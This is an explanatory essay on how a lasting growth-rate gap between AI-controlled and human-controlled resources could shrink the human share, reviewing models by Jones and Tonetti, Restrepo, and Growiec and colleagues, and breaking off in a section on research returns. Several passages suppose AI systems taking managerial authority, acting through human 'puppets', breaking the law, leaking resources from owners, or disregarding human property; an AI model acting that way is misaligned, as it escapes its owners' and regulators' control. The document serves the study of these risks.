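# Forces that could cap or reverse an AI growth-rate advantage

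## How a lasting growth gap shrinks the human share, and what could stop it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems would have a growth-rate advantage if the resources they control grew by a larger percentage each year than the resources humans control. These resources include money, companies, land, machines, and the chips and data centres (compute) on which AI systems run. Because growth compounds, a difference of a few percentage points a year, if it lasts long enough, leaves the slower side with a negligible share of the total, however large its head start and even if nobody takes anything from it.

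A brake is any force that narrows, ends or reverses the difference in growth between AIs and humans, or that moves resources from the AI side to the human side. Output may depend on a few tasks that only people can do, so that those tasks limit total output. Land and energy run out. Humans may own the machines and collect the returns, governments may tax AI wealth, and states may agree to cap its growth. The most important difference among brakes is whether they give humans a floor, a level above zero that their share does not fall below in the long run, or only delay the decline.

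### The arithmetic

The human share, h, is the fraction of all wealth that humans control at a given moment. Their share of yearly income, or of a single resource such as land, can be quite different. The growth gap, Δ, is the yearly growth rate of AI-controlled resources minus that of human-controlled resources, before any transfer between the two.

The decline is easiest to follow through the odds, h/(1−h), which equal human wealth divided by AI wealth. A share of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Human wealth grows at one rate and AI wealth at another, and whatever growth they have in common cancels when one divides them. Only the gap remains:

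odds after t years = starting odds × e^(−Δt)

So it makes no difference to the share whether the world economy as a whole grows by 1% a year or by 30%. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and the gap is 5% a year. They are down to half after about 92 years and to 1% after about 184. With a gap of 50% a year the same two points arrive after about 9 and 18 years. (These figures, and the others below that carry no source, are illustrative arithmetic on the formula. Neither the 5% nor the 99% is an estimate of anything.)

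The decline is also hard to see at first. The human share falls by roughly Δ × h × (1−h) a year. At a share of 99% and a gap of 5%, it falls by a twentieth of a percentage point a year, too little for any statistical office to notice. After forty years humans still hold 93%. Once the share reaches 50%, it falls by 1.25 points a year.

### When the share survives a gap

A real gap would hardly stay constant, and the formula extends easily to one that changes. Add up the gap over all the years so far and put the total in place of Δt. The odds then depend on that total and on nothing else about the path. Hence a test: if nobody transfers resources between the two sides, h stays above zero in the long run only if the gap, summed over all future time, comes to a finite number. (A gap that swings between positive and negative passes if its running total stays below some ceiling.)

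Three cases, all starting from a 99% human share and a 5% gap, show how the test works. In the first, the gap stays constant, so its total grows without limit and the human share goes to zero. In the second, the gap decays by 2% a year. Its total over all time is 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, so the odds settle at 99 × e^(−2.5), about 8 to 1, which is a human share of 89%. In the third, the gap shrinks as 1/(20+t), with t in years. This gap also approaches zero, but its total still grows without limit, as a logarithm does, so the human share still goes to zero.

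| Growth gap | Human share, year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Year 1,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 89% | 40% | 0.4% | about 0 | 0 |
| 5%, decaying by 2% a year | 95% | 92% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 1/(20+t), starting at 5% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 66% | 0 |

For the first two centuries, humans hold a larger share under the 1/t gap than under either of the other two, but only the decaying gap keeps their share above a floor. A brake that visibly slows the divergence may therefore greatly benefit people over the next few generations without changing the eventual outcome, and early data on the human share would not show whether it will level off or keep falling. However, the share takes almost 2,000 years to fall to one half under the 1/t gap, so it is debatable whether its eventual decline toward zero should alarm anyone.

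The natural benchmark is a growth gap of zero, which Paul Christiano's essay *Machine Intelligence and Capital* describes. If someone owns 1% of the world's resources and 1% of its machine intelligences share their values, that person can pass those values on to 1% of the new machines, and so probably still has a 1% share a period later. A machine economy does not by itself shrink anyone's share. A gap opens only if one side saves a larger fraction of its income, earns a higher return, or can use its wealth in ways the other side cannot.

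### Whose resources are "AI resources"?

The formula works for any two groups, so the result depends on who is put in each. Writers on the subject divide the groups differently, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

The narrowest definition counts only what AI systems legally own, and several American states are legislating to keep that at zero. Ohio's House Bill 469, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), would declare that an AI system is not a person and bar it from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures with laws or bills that deny AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which also includes bills with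 related provisions, counts twelve states since 2022 and four bills passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. If every jurisdiction effectively banned AI property, the human share of legally owned wealth would always be 100%, whatever happened in the economy, which is a reason not to rely much on legal title.

A wider definition counts every resource whose use AI systems decide, including those they manage for nominal human owners. The growth gap above uses "AI-controlled resources" in this sense. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, discusses "A-corps", corporations that AI systems run and humans own. It considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and so speed up human disempowerment. It replies that owners have no natural inclination to let company assets serve an AI's private goals, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate.

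An owner's reluctance helps only if the owner can see where the assets go. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a "resource leak", in which AI agents absorb resources that could otherwise go to human consumption or reinvestment. If the leak grows faster than productivity, the modelled economy runs down its capital while measured GDP soars, because the agents' enormous number of transactions all count towards it. The model also has a stable regime, in which the agents' surplus covers both their own resource costs and a large rise in human consumption, but GDP figures alone would not distinguish the two regimes.

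However, management by AI need not be a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that an aligned system, one that pursues what the people it acts for want, could increase their effective control. If an aligned AI manages a pension fund for its members, the fund is AI-controlled under the wider definition but human-controlled in most senses the members would care about. The better alignment works, the more the wider definition overstates the loss and the less the legal definition understates it.

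The choice changes how to read current figures. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cumulative computing power devoted to frontier AI models doubles every six months. That growth rate is not Δ, because companies with human shareholders own most of those chips, and the doubling counts towards an AI share only to the extent that AI systems decide what the chips do.

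Some authors have a different outcome in mind, in which a few humans own the AI systems and, through them, nearly everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once machines can fully replace labour, and without a strongly progressive tax on capital, approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are richest at the transition or to their heirs, and among these to the ones who save most and invest for the long run. They start from existing inequality. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution stand at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of public shares at over 0.9. In their scenario h stays at 100% while the share of *most* humans goes to zero, by the same formula with "the rich" in place of "AI". A reader commenting on the essay disagrees, arguing that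 fast technological change creates new forms of capital, which AI systems will know more about than human investors do, so the human share of capital itself will more likely fall to roughly nothing.

For someone with no capital, whether people or autonomous AI systems collect the gains may matter less than it seems. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same in their framework whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems. But the difference matters a good deal when choosing how to stop the human share from shrinking, because human billionaires vote, have heirs and have physical bodies, and courts already have ways to enforce rulings against them.

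### An economy that splits in two

Growiec and colleagues also give one of the clearest descriptions of how the human share of income could vanish without anyone stealing from humans. In their model, output requires both physical capital, which includes compute and robots, and cognitive work to direct it. Humans and AI can both supply the cognitive work. As long as AI is a tool, or can fully automate only some of the essential tasks, human thinking is the scarce input and humans keep a substantial share of total income.

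That changes with "transformative AI", which they define as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do. Such AI can take over cognitive work and scale up to whatever hardware exists. The human contribution to output becomes negligible, machines become the bottleneck, and the capital share (the fraction of all income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital) approaches one. How close labour's share comes to zero is disputed. Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that it reaches zero only under special conditions, such as machines being perfect substitutes for people.

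Up to this point, human-owned companies administer what AI earns. In what the paper calls a "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI for transformative AI), the systems administer the proceeds themselves. Managers may have willingly given them that authority to gain market share, or the systems may have taken it. The systems might have legal personhood or the power to sign agreements for a parent company. They could also work through human "puppets" or break the law, so a ban on AI property might not be enough to stop them. The AI systems respect human property rights over physical capital, and both sides accumulate machines in parallel. Even so, the paper projects that the fraction AI owns will approach one, because growth accelerates and the AI side captures all of the acceleration.

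After rising temporarily, inequality among humans may meanwhile fall. The human part of the economy could return to something like its old distribution, relatively stagnant while the AI part booms. A government that tracked only its citizens' Gini coefficient would conclude that things were improving.

The paper asserts this outcome more than it derives it. It deliberately leaves saving behaviour and market structure unspecified, and its human sector falls behind because it runs human-owned machines on human thinking, with at most some tool-like AI to help. But if the owners could rent those machines to the AI sector at the going rate, and saved as large a fraction of the rent as the AI systems save of theirs, their wealth would grow just as fast and the gap would be zero, as in Christiano's benchmark. The human share vanishes only if humans lack access to the AI sector's returns or consume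 a larger fraction of their income than the AI systems do. Both are plausible, since people must consume to live and the best investments are often closed to outsiders. But both are extra assumptions that don't follow from respect for property rights.

According to the paper, the peaceful version is unlikely to be secure either. Two economies on one finite planet may conflict over energy, land or minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property altogether. That would make the paper's redistribution policies irrelevant, and its policy analysis assumes that AI continues to respect human property.

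### What a vanishing share would mean for people

People's lives can differ greatly even when the human share is small. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, including the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and do something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence by humanity as a whole over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinctions also apply to a growth gap, which can exist without such a seizure.

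Of the three, a vanishing share leads most directly to disenfranchisement. If AI systems direct 99.9% of all resources, they mostly decide what civilisation builds and where it goes. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilisation. Daily life on Earth could be excellent, but humans would hold a minute share of resources and have no say in the broadest course of events. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone out of slight concern for people, or because human weapons would do them too much damage if they tried to take it. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks the outcome is.

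Incapacitation depends on how much people have in absolute terms, not on the ratio, and on whether AI systems would take what is left. Bales thinks the latter depends largely on the scope of the systems' goals. Modest aims require only modest resources, but systems with unbounded aims might take what people live on, even without hostility. The growth gap also depends on the scope of these goals, because it lasts only if AI systems keep reinvesting and never reach a point where they have enough. A rich AI could direct human labour by paying for it, though Bales notes that under some accounts this would not be domination if people benefited. A system far more capable than humans might also have little use for their labour.

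Matthew Barnett objects to treating the human share as the thing to protect. Commenting in April 2024 on Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), a forum post that shares a paper by Leonard Dung, he distinguished a world in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well from one in which they are permanently poor and oppressed. He considers the first outcome acceptable and more or less the default. In a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argued that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the world is not zero-sum.

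The arithmetic largely supports his view. If human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 8%, the human share falls from 99% to 1% in 184 years, but total human wealth grows about 250-fold. If the population stays constant, average wealth per person grows by the same factor.

But the argument only holds for wealth that can grow. For a resource in fixed supply, such as land or the sunlight that reaches the Earth, a smaller share is a smaller amount, and someone with 250 times the money may still be outbid for a field by someone with millions of times the money. The argument also assumes that those who own nearly everything will keep honouring the claims of those who own very little. Dung replied to Barnett that his own paper was about the bad case, oppression or extinction, though he thought the good case significant too. Barnett's confidence in the good case rests on a general finding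 that war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade and negotiation do. In the same thread, Wei Dai doubted that economists understand the causes of war well enough to rely on this finding. If the AI side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and the human side thinks its own chance is 50%, each will demand more than the other is willing to give.

So a falling h is a poor measure of welfare, but a better measure of influence and perhaps of safety. People who disagree with Barnett mostly do so because they think the safety of a small holding depends on how much influence its holder has.

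### Four ways a brake can act

Scarce human tasks, diminishing returns in research, or human owners who earn the same return as AI systems would all narrow the growth gap. Under the finite-total test, they keep the human share above a floor only if the gap closes completely or fades fast enough for its total over time to converge. Permanently halving a 5% gap would only delay the human share's fall to 1% from year 184 to year 368.

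Growth can also end for both sides when some finite resource is fully in use. The total gap then stops rising and the human share stays fixed, so long as neither side starts to buy out or dispossess the other. The size of that share depends on when growth ends. Humans keep 89% if a 5% gap lasts for 50 years before then, but only about 5% if it lasts for 150 years.

Transfers move wealth to humans without changing the growth gap, for example through taxes or by giving people part of the capital. The test assumes no transfers, but regular ones can hold up the human share even if the gap never closes. A single transfer only delays the decline. With a gap of 5%, if a settlement raised the human share from one half of all wealth back to 99%, the share would fall to one half again after 92 years.

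Finally, people can use a law or treaty to cap what AI systems may control or how fast their holdings may grow. While a cap holds, the gap can be zero or negative. If the cap lapses after thirty years and the old gap returns, the decline in the human share is delayed by thirty years but otherwise unchanged. Caps and compulsory transfers also need someone strong enough to keep enforcing them against a side that may by then hold most of the wealth.

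## Bottlenecks in production and the value of scarce human work

A farmer whose harvest doubles earns less than before if the price of grain falls by more than half. Something similar could happen to AI systems if the economy still needs human work while they produce more and more of everything else. The price of what they produce may fall so far that their share of income shrinks even as their output rises sharply. This limit requires no government action. Its strength depends on how much the economy needs the remaining human tasks, and for how long.

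### When faster growth earns a smaller share

Economists usually describe this effect with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Suppose output depends on two inputs, the work of AI systems and the work of humans. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then

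AI income / human income = constant × (AI input / human input)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ = 1, the exponent is zero, and each input's share of income stays the same however fast either input grows. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, the inputs are complements, and the faster-growing input earns a shrinking share. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the faster-growing input earns a growing share.

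Suppose AI work grows 1,000-fold relative to human work. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the price of a unit of AI work falls a million-fold relative to the human wage, so AI income falls 1,000-fold relative to human income. If they are substitutes, with σ = 2, the relative price falls only about 32-fold, so AI income rises about 32-fold relative to human income. If AI work earned 10% of all income at the start, its share would end at about 0.01% in the first case and about 78% in the second.

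The formula also applies to growth rates. If AI input grows g percentage points a year faster than human input, AI income grows g × (σ−1)/σ percentage points a year faster than human income. At σ = 0.5 this equals −g, so the faster AI input grows relative to human input, the faster AI income falls relative to human income.

However, a single elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and humans doesn't account for the possibility that AI systems take over tasks people used to do. A self-driving car may replace a taxi driver perfectly, while driving and road repair remain complements. Whether human work stays scarce depends on how easily one task can substitute for another and on who or what can do each task.

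### What past automation suggests

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model that separates these two things. Output requires a fixed set of tasks. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and a firm uses whichever does the job more cheaply. Across tasks, σ is below 1, so every task is essential. Even if the economy could perform every task but one in infinite amounts, total output would be no larger than the output of that one task. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. The standard example, also used in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

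Capital's share of income falls when machines get better at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheaper, and rises when machines take over more tasks. In the American private business sector, the share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023, so the two effects roughly cancelled out between 1950 and 2000.

To measure them, Jones and Tonetti use official accounts for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture over nearly the same period, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. They split the growth of total factor productivity (growth in output beyond what more labour and capital explain) as follows:

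productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

The baseline combines how much better people get at a given task with any general improvement that affects all tasks. Separating the terms requires knowing how fast firms automated, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti therefore used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more tasks for each sector, all of them essential, possible in principle for people to do, and present both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade, a measurement the two economists call "heroic". By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks passed to machines each year.

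They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks at which human labour is expensive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are easy for machines, while tasks people do without thinking, such as walking, are hard for machines.

On these assumptions, machines improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every sector studied (3.6 points in private business as a whole). The baseline rate of improvement for people in private business was about zero. This is plausible because the official figures already exclude the effect of more schooling. A graduate today, working without a computer, probably inverts matrices little better than a graduate did in 1950.

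The most important result for the human share of income comes from a thought experiment in which firms stop automating further tasks in 1950, while machines and people keep improving at their historical rates. The private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023, and the capital share would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%. Although machines improved quickly, their owners kept their share of income only because firms kept automating tasks that people had done.

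The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. If the true automation rate was half the chatbot's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87% to 57%. The estimates also changed between versions. The abstract of the February 2026 draft, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a lead of at least 5 points. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave that month, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The March draft carries a warning that its numbers may change again.

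### How low is σ?

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite a mean of 0.3 from a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. These estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. That elasticity must be larger than the one between tasks, because firms can respond to a high wage by automating a task, so the estimates are upper limits for σ. But they come from decades when machines could do only some of the work, so they are weak evidence about what happens once machines can do nearly all of it.

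Computers offer a more concrete check. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American private-sector income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computer prices fell faster than computer use grew, as one would expect at σ below 1. Jones features this evidence prominently in his May 2026 talk, and it is probably the best single piece of evidence that bottlenecks can limit growth. However, it comes from a technology that grew explosively but needed people to tell it what to do, and AI agents that need less direction might behave differently.

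Weak links also limit how much an economy gains when one kind of work becomes free. If tasks with a fraction s of all income become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2% richer at σ = 0.5 and less than 1% richer at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by only about 18% at σ = 0.3. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 50%, at 0.75 output more than triples, and at 1 it becomes infinite. An error of a few tenths in σ can therefore change the predicted gain from modest to transformative. Whenever σ is below 1, the price of the infinitely productive tasks falls to zero, and all income goes to whoever performs the remaining tasks.

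### Growth that speeds up slowly

The second half of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses the model to simulate future growth. In this part, automation leads to more ideas, which improve machines and so lead to more automation. In the simulation that continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

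This simulation has three versions, which differ in how many tasks people still do in the long run. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, the capital share eventally falls to zero and growth falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears, the capital share settles at about 36%. If machines can do everything from some date on, the capital share goes to 100% and growth explodes. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so early data would not show where the economy is heading. The same is true of the growth gaps that shrink at different speeds.

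The other simulation assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks are never automated. Infinite income is possible only because the model has no physical limits. In a faster version that Jones showed in May, growth is 13% in 2040.

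What separates the two futures is mainly the speed of automation. In the case where human tasks dwindle without quite vanishing, growth explodes if a measure of feedback exceeds 1, and this measure is roughly

(yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth of output

If people improve by 0.5% a year, output grows by 3% and σ is 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a value of about 1. A rate of 4%, as in the computer industry, gives about 2. So if firms automate the remaining human tasks a little more than twice as fast as they did over the last seventy years, growth explodes within four decades instead of accelerating almost unnoticeably.

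### The case against extrapolating

Critics focus on this speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to an earlier draft, points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago, and its calibration gives no special weight to the last three to five years. In the model, ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have good reason to direct research at whichever task is holding them up. The model also has no separate loop in which AI systems improve AI systems (how far that loop can run depends on the returns to research effort). Nor does it include digital workers, a stock of AI labour that companies could expand through investment to compensate directly for the slow growth of the human workforce. Coey concedes that listing such extensions is much easier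 than building them.

The point about directed research deserves more weight than the others, because the scarcity that makes human work valuable also increases the reward for replacing it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task once the machine's productivity per dollar of rent matches the worker's productivity per dollar of wages. If wages for that task rise tenfold relative to the rent, a machine needs only a tenth of the productivity previously required to be worth using. In the model, this incentive affects firms' choices between workers and existing machines, but not inventors' choices about what to invent.

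A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor goes further, predicting growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It notes that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much, and predicts that around 2030 robots will do general labour as well as a typical human. After that, the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply. Human workers would then gain nothing from a low σ, however low it was.

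This logic is sound, but the forecast is much less certain because it partly assumes that trends in cognitive benchmarks and in the length of tasks AI systems can complete will extend to physical work. Jones and Tonetti treat their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of the two. The disagreement is about how long people will still be needed for the last few per cent of tasks, which seventy years of data on earlier automation, such as combine harvesters and spreadsheets, cannot settle.

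### When compute can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and that total compute grows without limit. He defines AGI as the know-how to do any economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. For physical work, he counts the energy and machinery that the computers control as part of the compute.

He distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, in that output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but output can grow without limit even if the amount of this work and the value of an extra unit of it both stay bounded.

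His main result is that compute eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, which may seem to conflict with comparative advantage. Under that principle, two trading partners gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything, so humans could keep a few essential tasks and trade with the machines. But compute keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't, so the economy would have more and more of everything except those tasks. The value of an extra hour of them would rise without limit, while the compute needed to replicate that hour costs a finite amount. At some point it would become worthwhile to use compute for those tasks too.

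From then on, compute and people no longer multiply each other's output. They simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replicate all human work)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Each worker earns A times the compute it would take to replicate the most demanding thing that worker can do. This wage is positive, because a person who does a job frees compute for other uses. But it stops growing, while compute does not. Labour's share of income equals the compute-equivalent of all human work divided by total compute plus that same amount, and it goes to zero. People who do supplementary work fare no better. If their wages rose above the cost of the compute that could replace them, firms would replace them.

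Restrepo's figures give a sense of the distance. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and values a human at 10^15 to 10^18. Eight billion people would then be worth some 8,000 to 8 million times all existing computers, so compute would have to double 13 to 23 times before machines earned half of all income. Since he also cites a long-run ceiling of 10^54, the human share could become unimaginably small after that. (The number of doublings is simple arithmetic on his figures, and it assumes AI systems that are as efficient as brains.)

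### Would workers at least be better off?

Wages can stay decent even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, and Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved into a zone without AI and produced as people used to, they would earn their old wages there. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been producing, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. If the move raised total output, it would already have happened in such a market. So current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

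Restrepo acknowledges a gap in the argument, since the zone needs land and energy and would have to compete for them with the AI economy. The argument also concerns total wages, so many individuals could lose. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their published comment, *Discussion*, note that the argument compares no automation with complete automation, whereas actual workers start from today's partial automation. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also worry that owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute, in which case none of the wage results would hold.

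Thompson and colleagues question when the labour share would approach zero more than whether it would. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but in figures they reproduce, the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Graphics chips and similar parallel processors, on which AI runs, have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that human labour would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If AI stays too expensive to be worth the investment, compute might stop growing before it far outweighs human work, and the labour share would then stay above zero.

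### Between the two limits

In the model of Growiec and colleagues, human work keeps a share of income until AI can do every essential task. The model separates the income of AI software from that of the hardware it runs on. While AI remains a tool, software becomes so abundant that its share of income goes to zero, and in the long run human work and physical capital split all income in constant proportions.

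If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, people move into the remaining tasks. Compared with AI as a tool, AI software may earn a large share of income for longer, and output rises much further, but the long-run income shares are the same. Even if AI can do every essential task, the gains go to its software only temporarily. All income eventually goes to physical capital, because software, however abundant, can run only on existing hardware.

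| Model | What stays human | Human work's share of yearly income in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 3% of tasks, forever | 100% |
| Jones and Tonetti | A set of tasks that shrinks but never vanishes | about 64% |
| Jones and Tonetti | Nothing, from some date on | 0 |
| Growiec and colleagues | All cognitive direction, or some essential tasks | a constant between 0 and 100% |
| Growiec and colleagues | No essential task | 0 |
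| Restrepo | At most supplementary work | 0 |

In Growiec and colleagues' framework, partial automation does not gradually reduce labour's long-run share of income. People end up with the same share whether AI does 10% or 99% of the essential tasks, and lose all of it only when AI does the last 1%. (The capital share falls to zero in Jones and Tonetti's first case but not in the corresponding case here, because Growiec and colleagues treat physical capital as a second scarce input that every task needs.) A government that waited for the labour share to fall before acting could wait a long time and then have little time to act.

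### Which tasks might stay human?

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Such work supports the human share only if the economy needs more of it as it grows. Restrepo's examples of possible supplementary work include literature, hospitality, design and the work of judges, and his examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics, science and security. He offers both lists only as illustrations.

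Physical work is the most natural candidate for an essential human task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds it to Restrepo's model and finds that labour keeps a positive share of income if some essential physical task can never be automated, or if compute stops growing before it can cover that task. Bara derives the share for σ = 1, where it equals the fixed weight of physical work in production. By the CES formula, the share would rise towards 100% at lower values of σ and fall to zero at higher ones. A task can therefore be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, with wages that rise forever, even as its share of income falls to zero.

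If physical work is very expensive but possible to automate, it delays full automation. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute to replicate as an hour of cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines can take over cognitive work after 12 years and physical work after 92, and in between labour holds half of all income. The inputs are rough guesses, and the example assumes no progress in robotics, so the compute needed to automate physical work stays constant. If compute doubled every year instead, the 92 years would shrink to about 27.

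Checking the work of AI systems could also become a bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that once agents can carry out almost any measurable task, growth depends on how much of their output people can verify. Automation gets cheaper as compute does, but the cost of verification depends on human time and experience. Income would then move to people who can certify results and accept liability for them.

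But the same paper explains why this position is unstable. Automating junior jobs removes the training through which people become experts, and senior experts record their knowledge in data that trains their replacements. Companies can also profit from deploying unverified agents when checking is expensive and the damage falls on others. Measured output can then keep growing without human checkers, even though verification is essential to getting what people want from AI. Liability law, one of the remedies the paper proposes, could make verification essential to growth as well, but this limit on growth would then depend on courts and legislators.

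That leaves work that people prefer other people to do. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle audiences pay to see. Restrepo doubts that such preferences are strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist, or deny a sick child the best available diagnosis, for the sake of the human touch. His doubt may be justified for medicine but not for sports. Thompson and colleagues also point out that unlimited growth requires only that some sufficient set of tasks can be automated, so sports could remain human forever without slowing the AI economy.

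If only humans care to hear human singers, all the money for their concerts comes from other humans. This keeps some human spending from going to AI systems, but it brings in no money from the AI side. Human performers would raise the human share of income only if AI systems, or the people who direct them, wanted to buy what they offer.

### Wages and wealth

Even a high labour share protects only what people earn each year. Wages turn into wealth only if people save some of them and can invest at the same return as everyone else. Suppose they can, and that AI systems own the rest of all capital and live on its returns. The human share of wealth then settles at

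h = (labour share × human saving rate) / (capital share × (AI saving rate − human saving rate))

or close to 100% if the formula gives more than that. With a labour share of 64%, people who save a tenth of their income and AI systems that reinvest everything, h settles at about 20%. This is a floor, although the AI systems save ten times as large a fraction of their income, because wages work like a regular transfer to the human side. With a labour share of 5% the floor drops to 0.6%. If people spend everything they earn, there is no floor at all, however high their wages. (The saving rates are invented for illustration.)

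In the paper version of his talk, Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to one essential link, such as the financial system, can severely harm the whole economy. The scarcity of human work limits what an AI system can earn in a market, but does little to limit the damage that the system, or someone using it, can do.

The protection also tends to end abruptly. According to Jones, radiologists have prospered so far because reading scans is only part of their job, and automating three quarters of a job can raise the wage for the rest. Automating the whole job lowers the wage, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers. Restrepo finds the same for whole groups of skills when algorithmic progress, rather than the supply of compute, sets the pace of automation. Workers who hold the last unautomated task earn a scarcity premium until a machine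 can do it, and then their wage drops at once to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today. Workers would lose that bargaining power, along with the premium, once they are no longer needed for any essential task.

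## Diminishing returns in AI research

An AI economy that no longer needs human workers may still run short of new ideas, because researchers can make each discovery only once and tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If each further improvement takes more research than the last, the growth of AI-controlled resources could slow even when AI systems do all the research.

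### When research speeds itself up

Economists usually describe research with an equation from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the work on weak links. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms, measured by how much a fixed amount of compute can do. Then

yearly improvement in A = constant × A^φ × (research input)^λ

The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, the same research effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains as A rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

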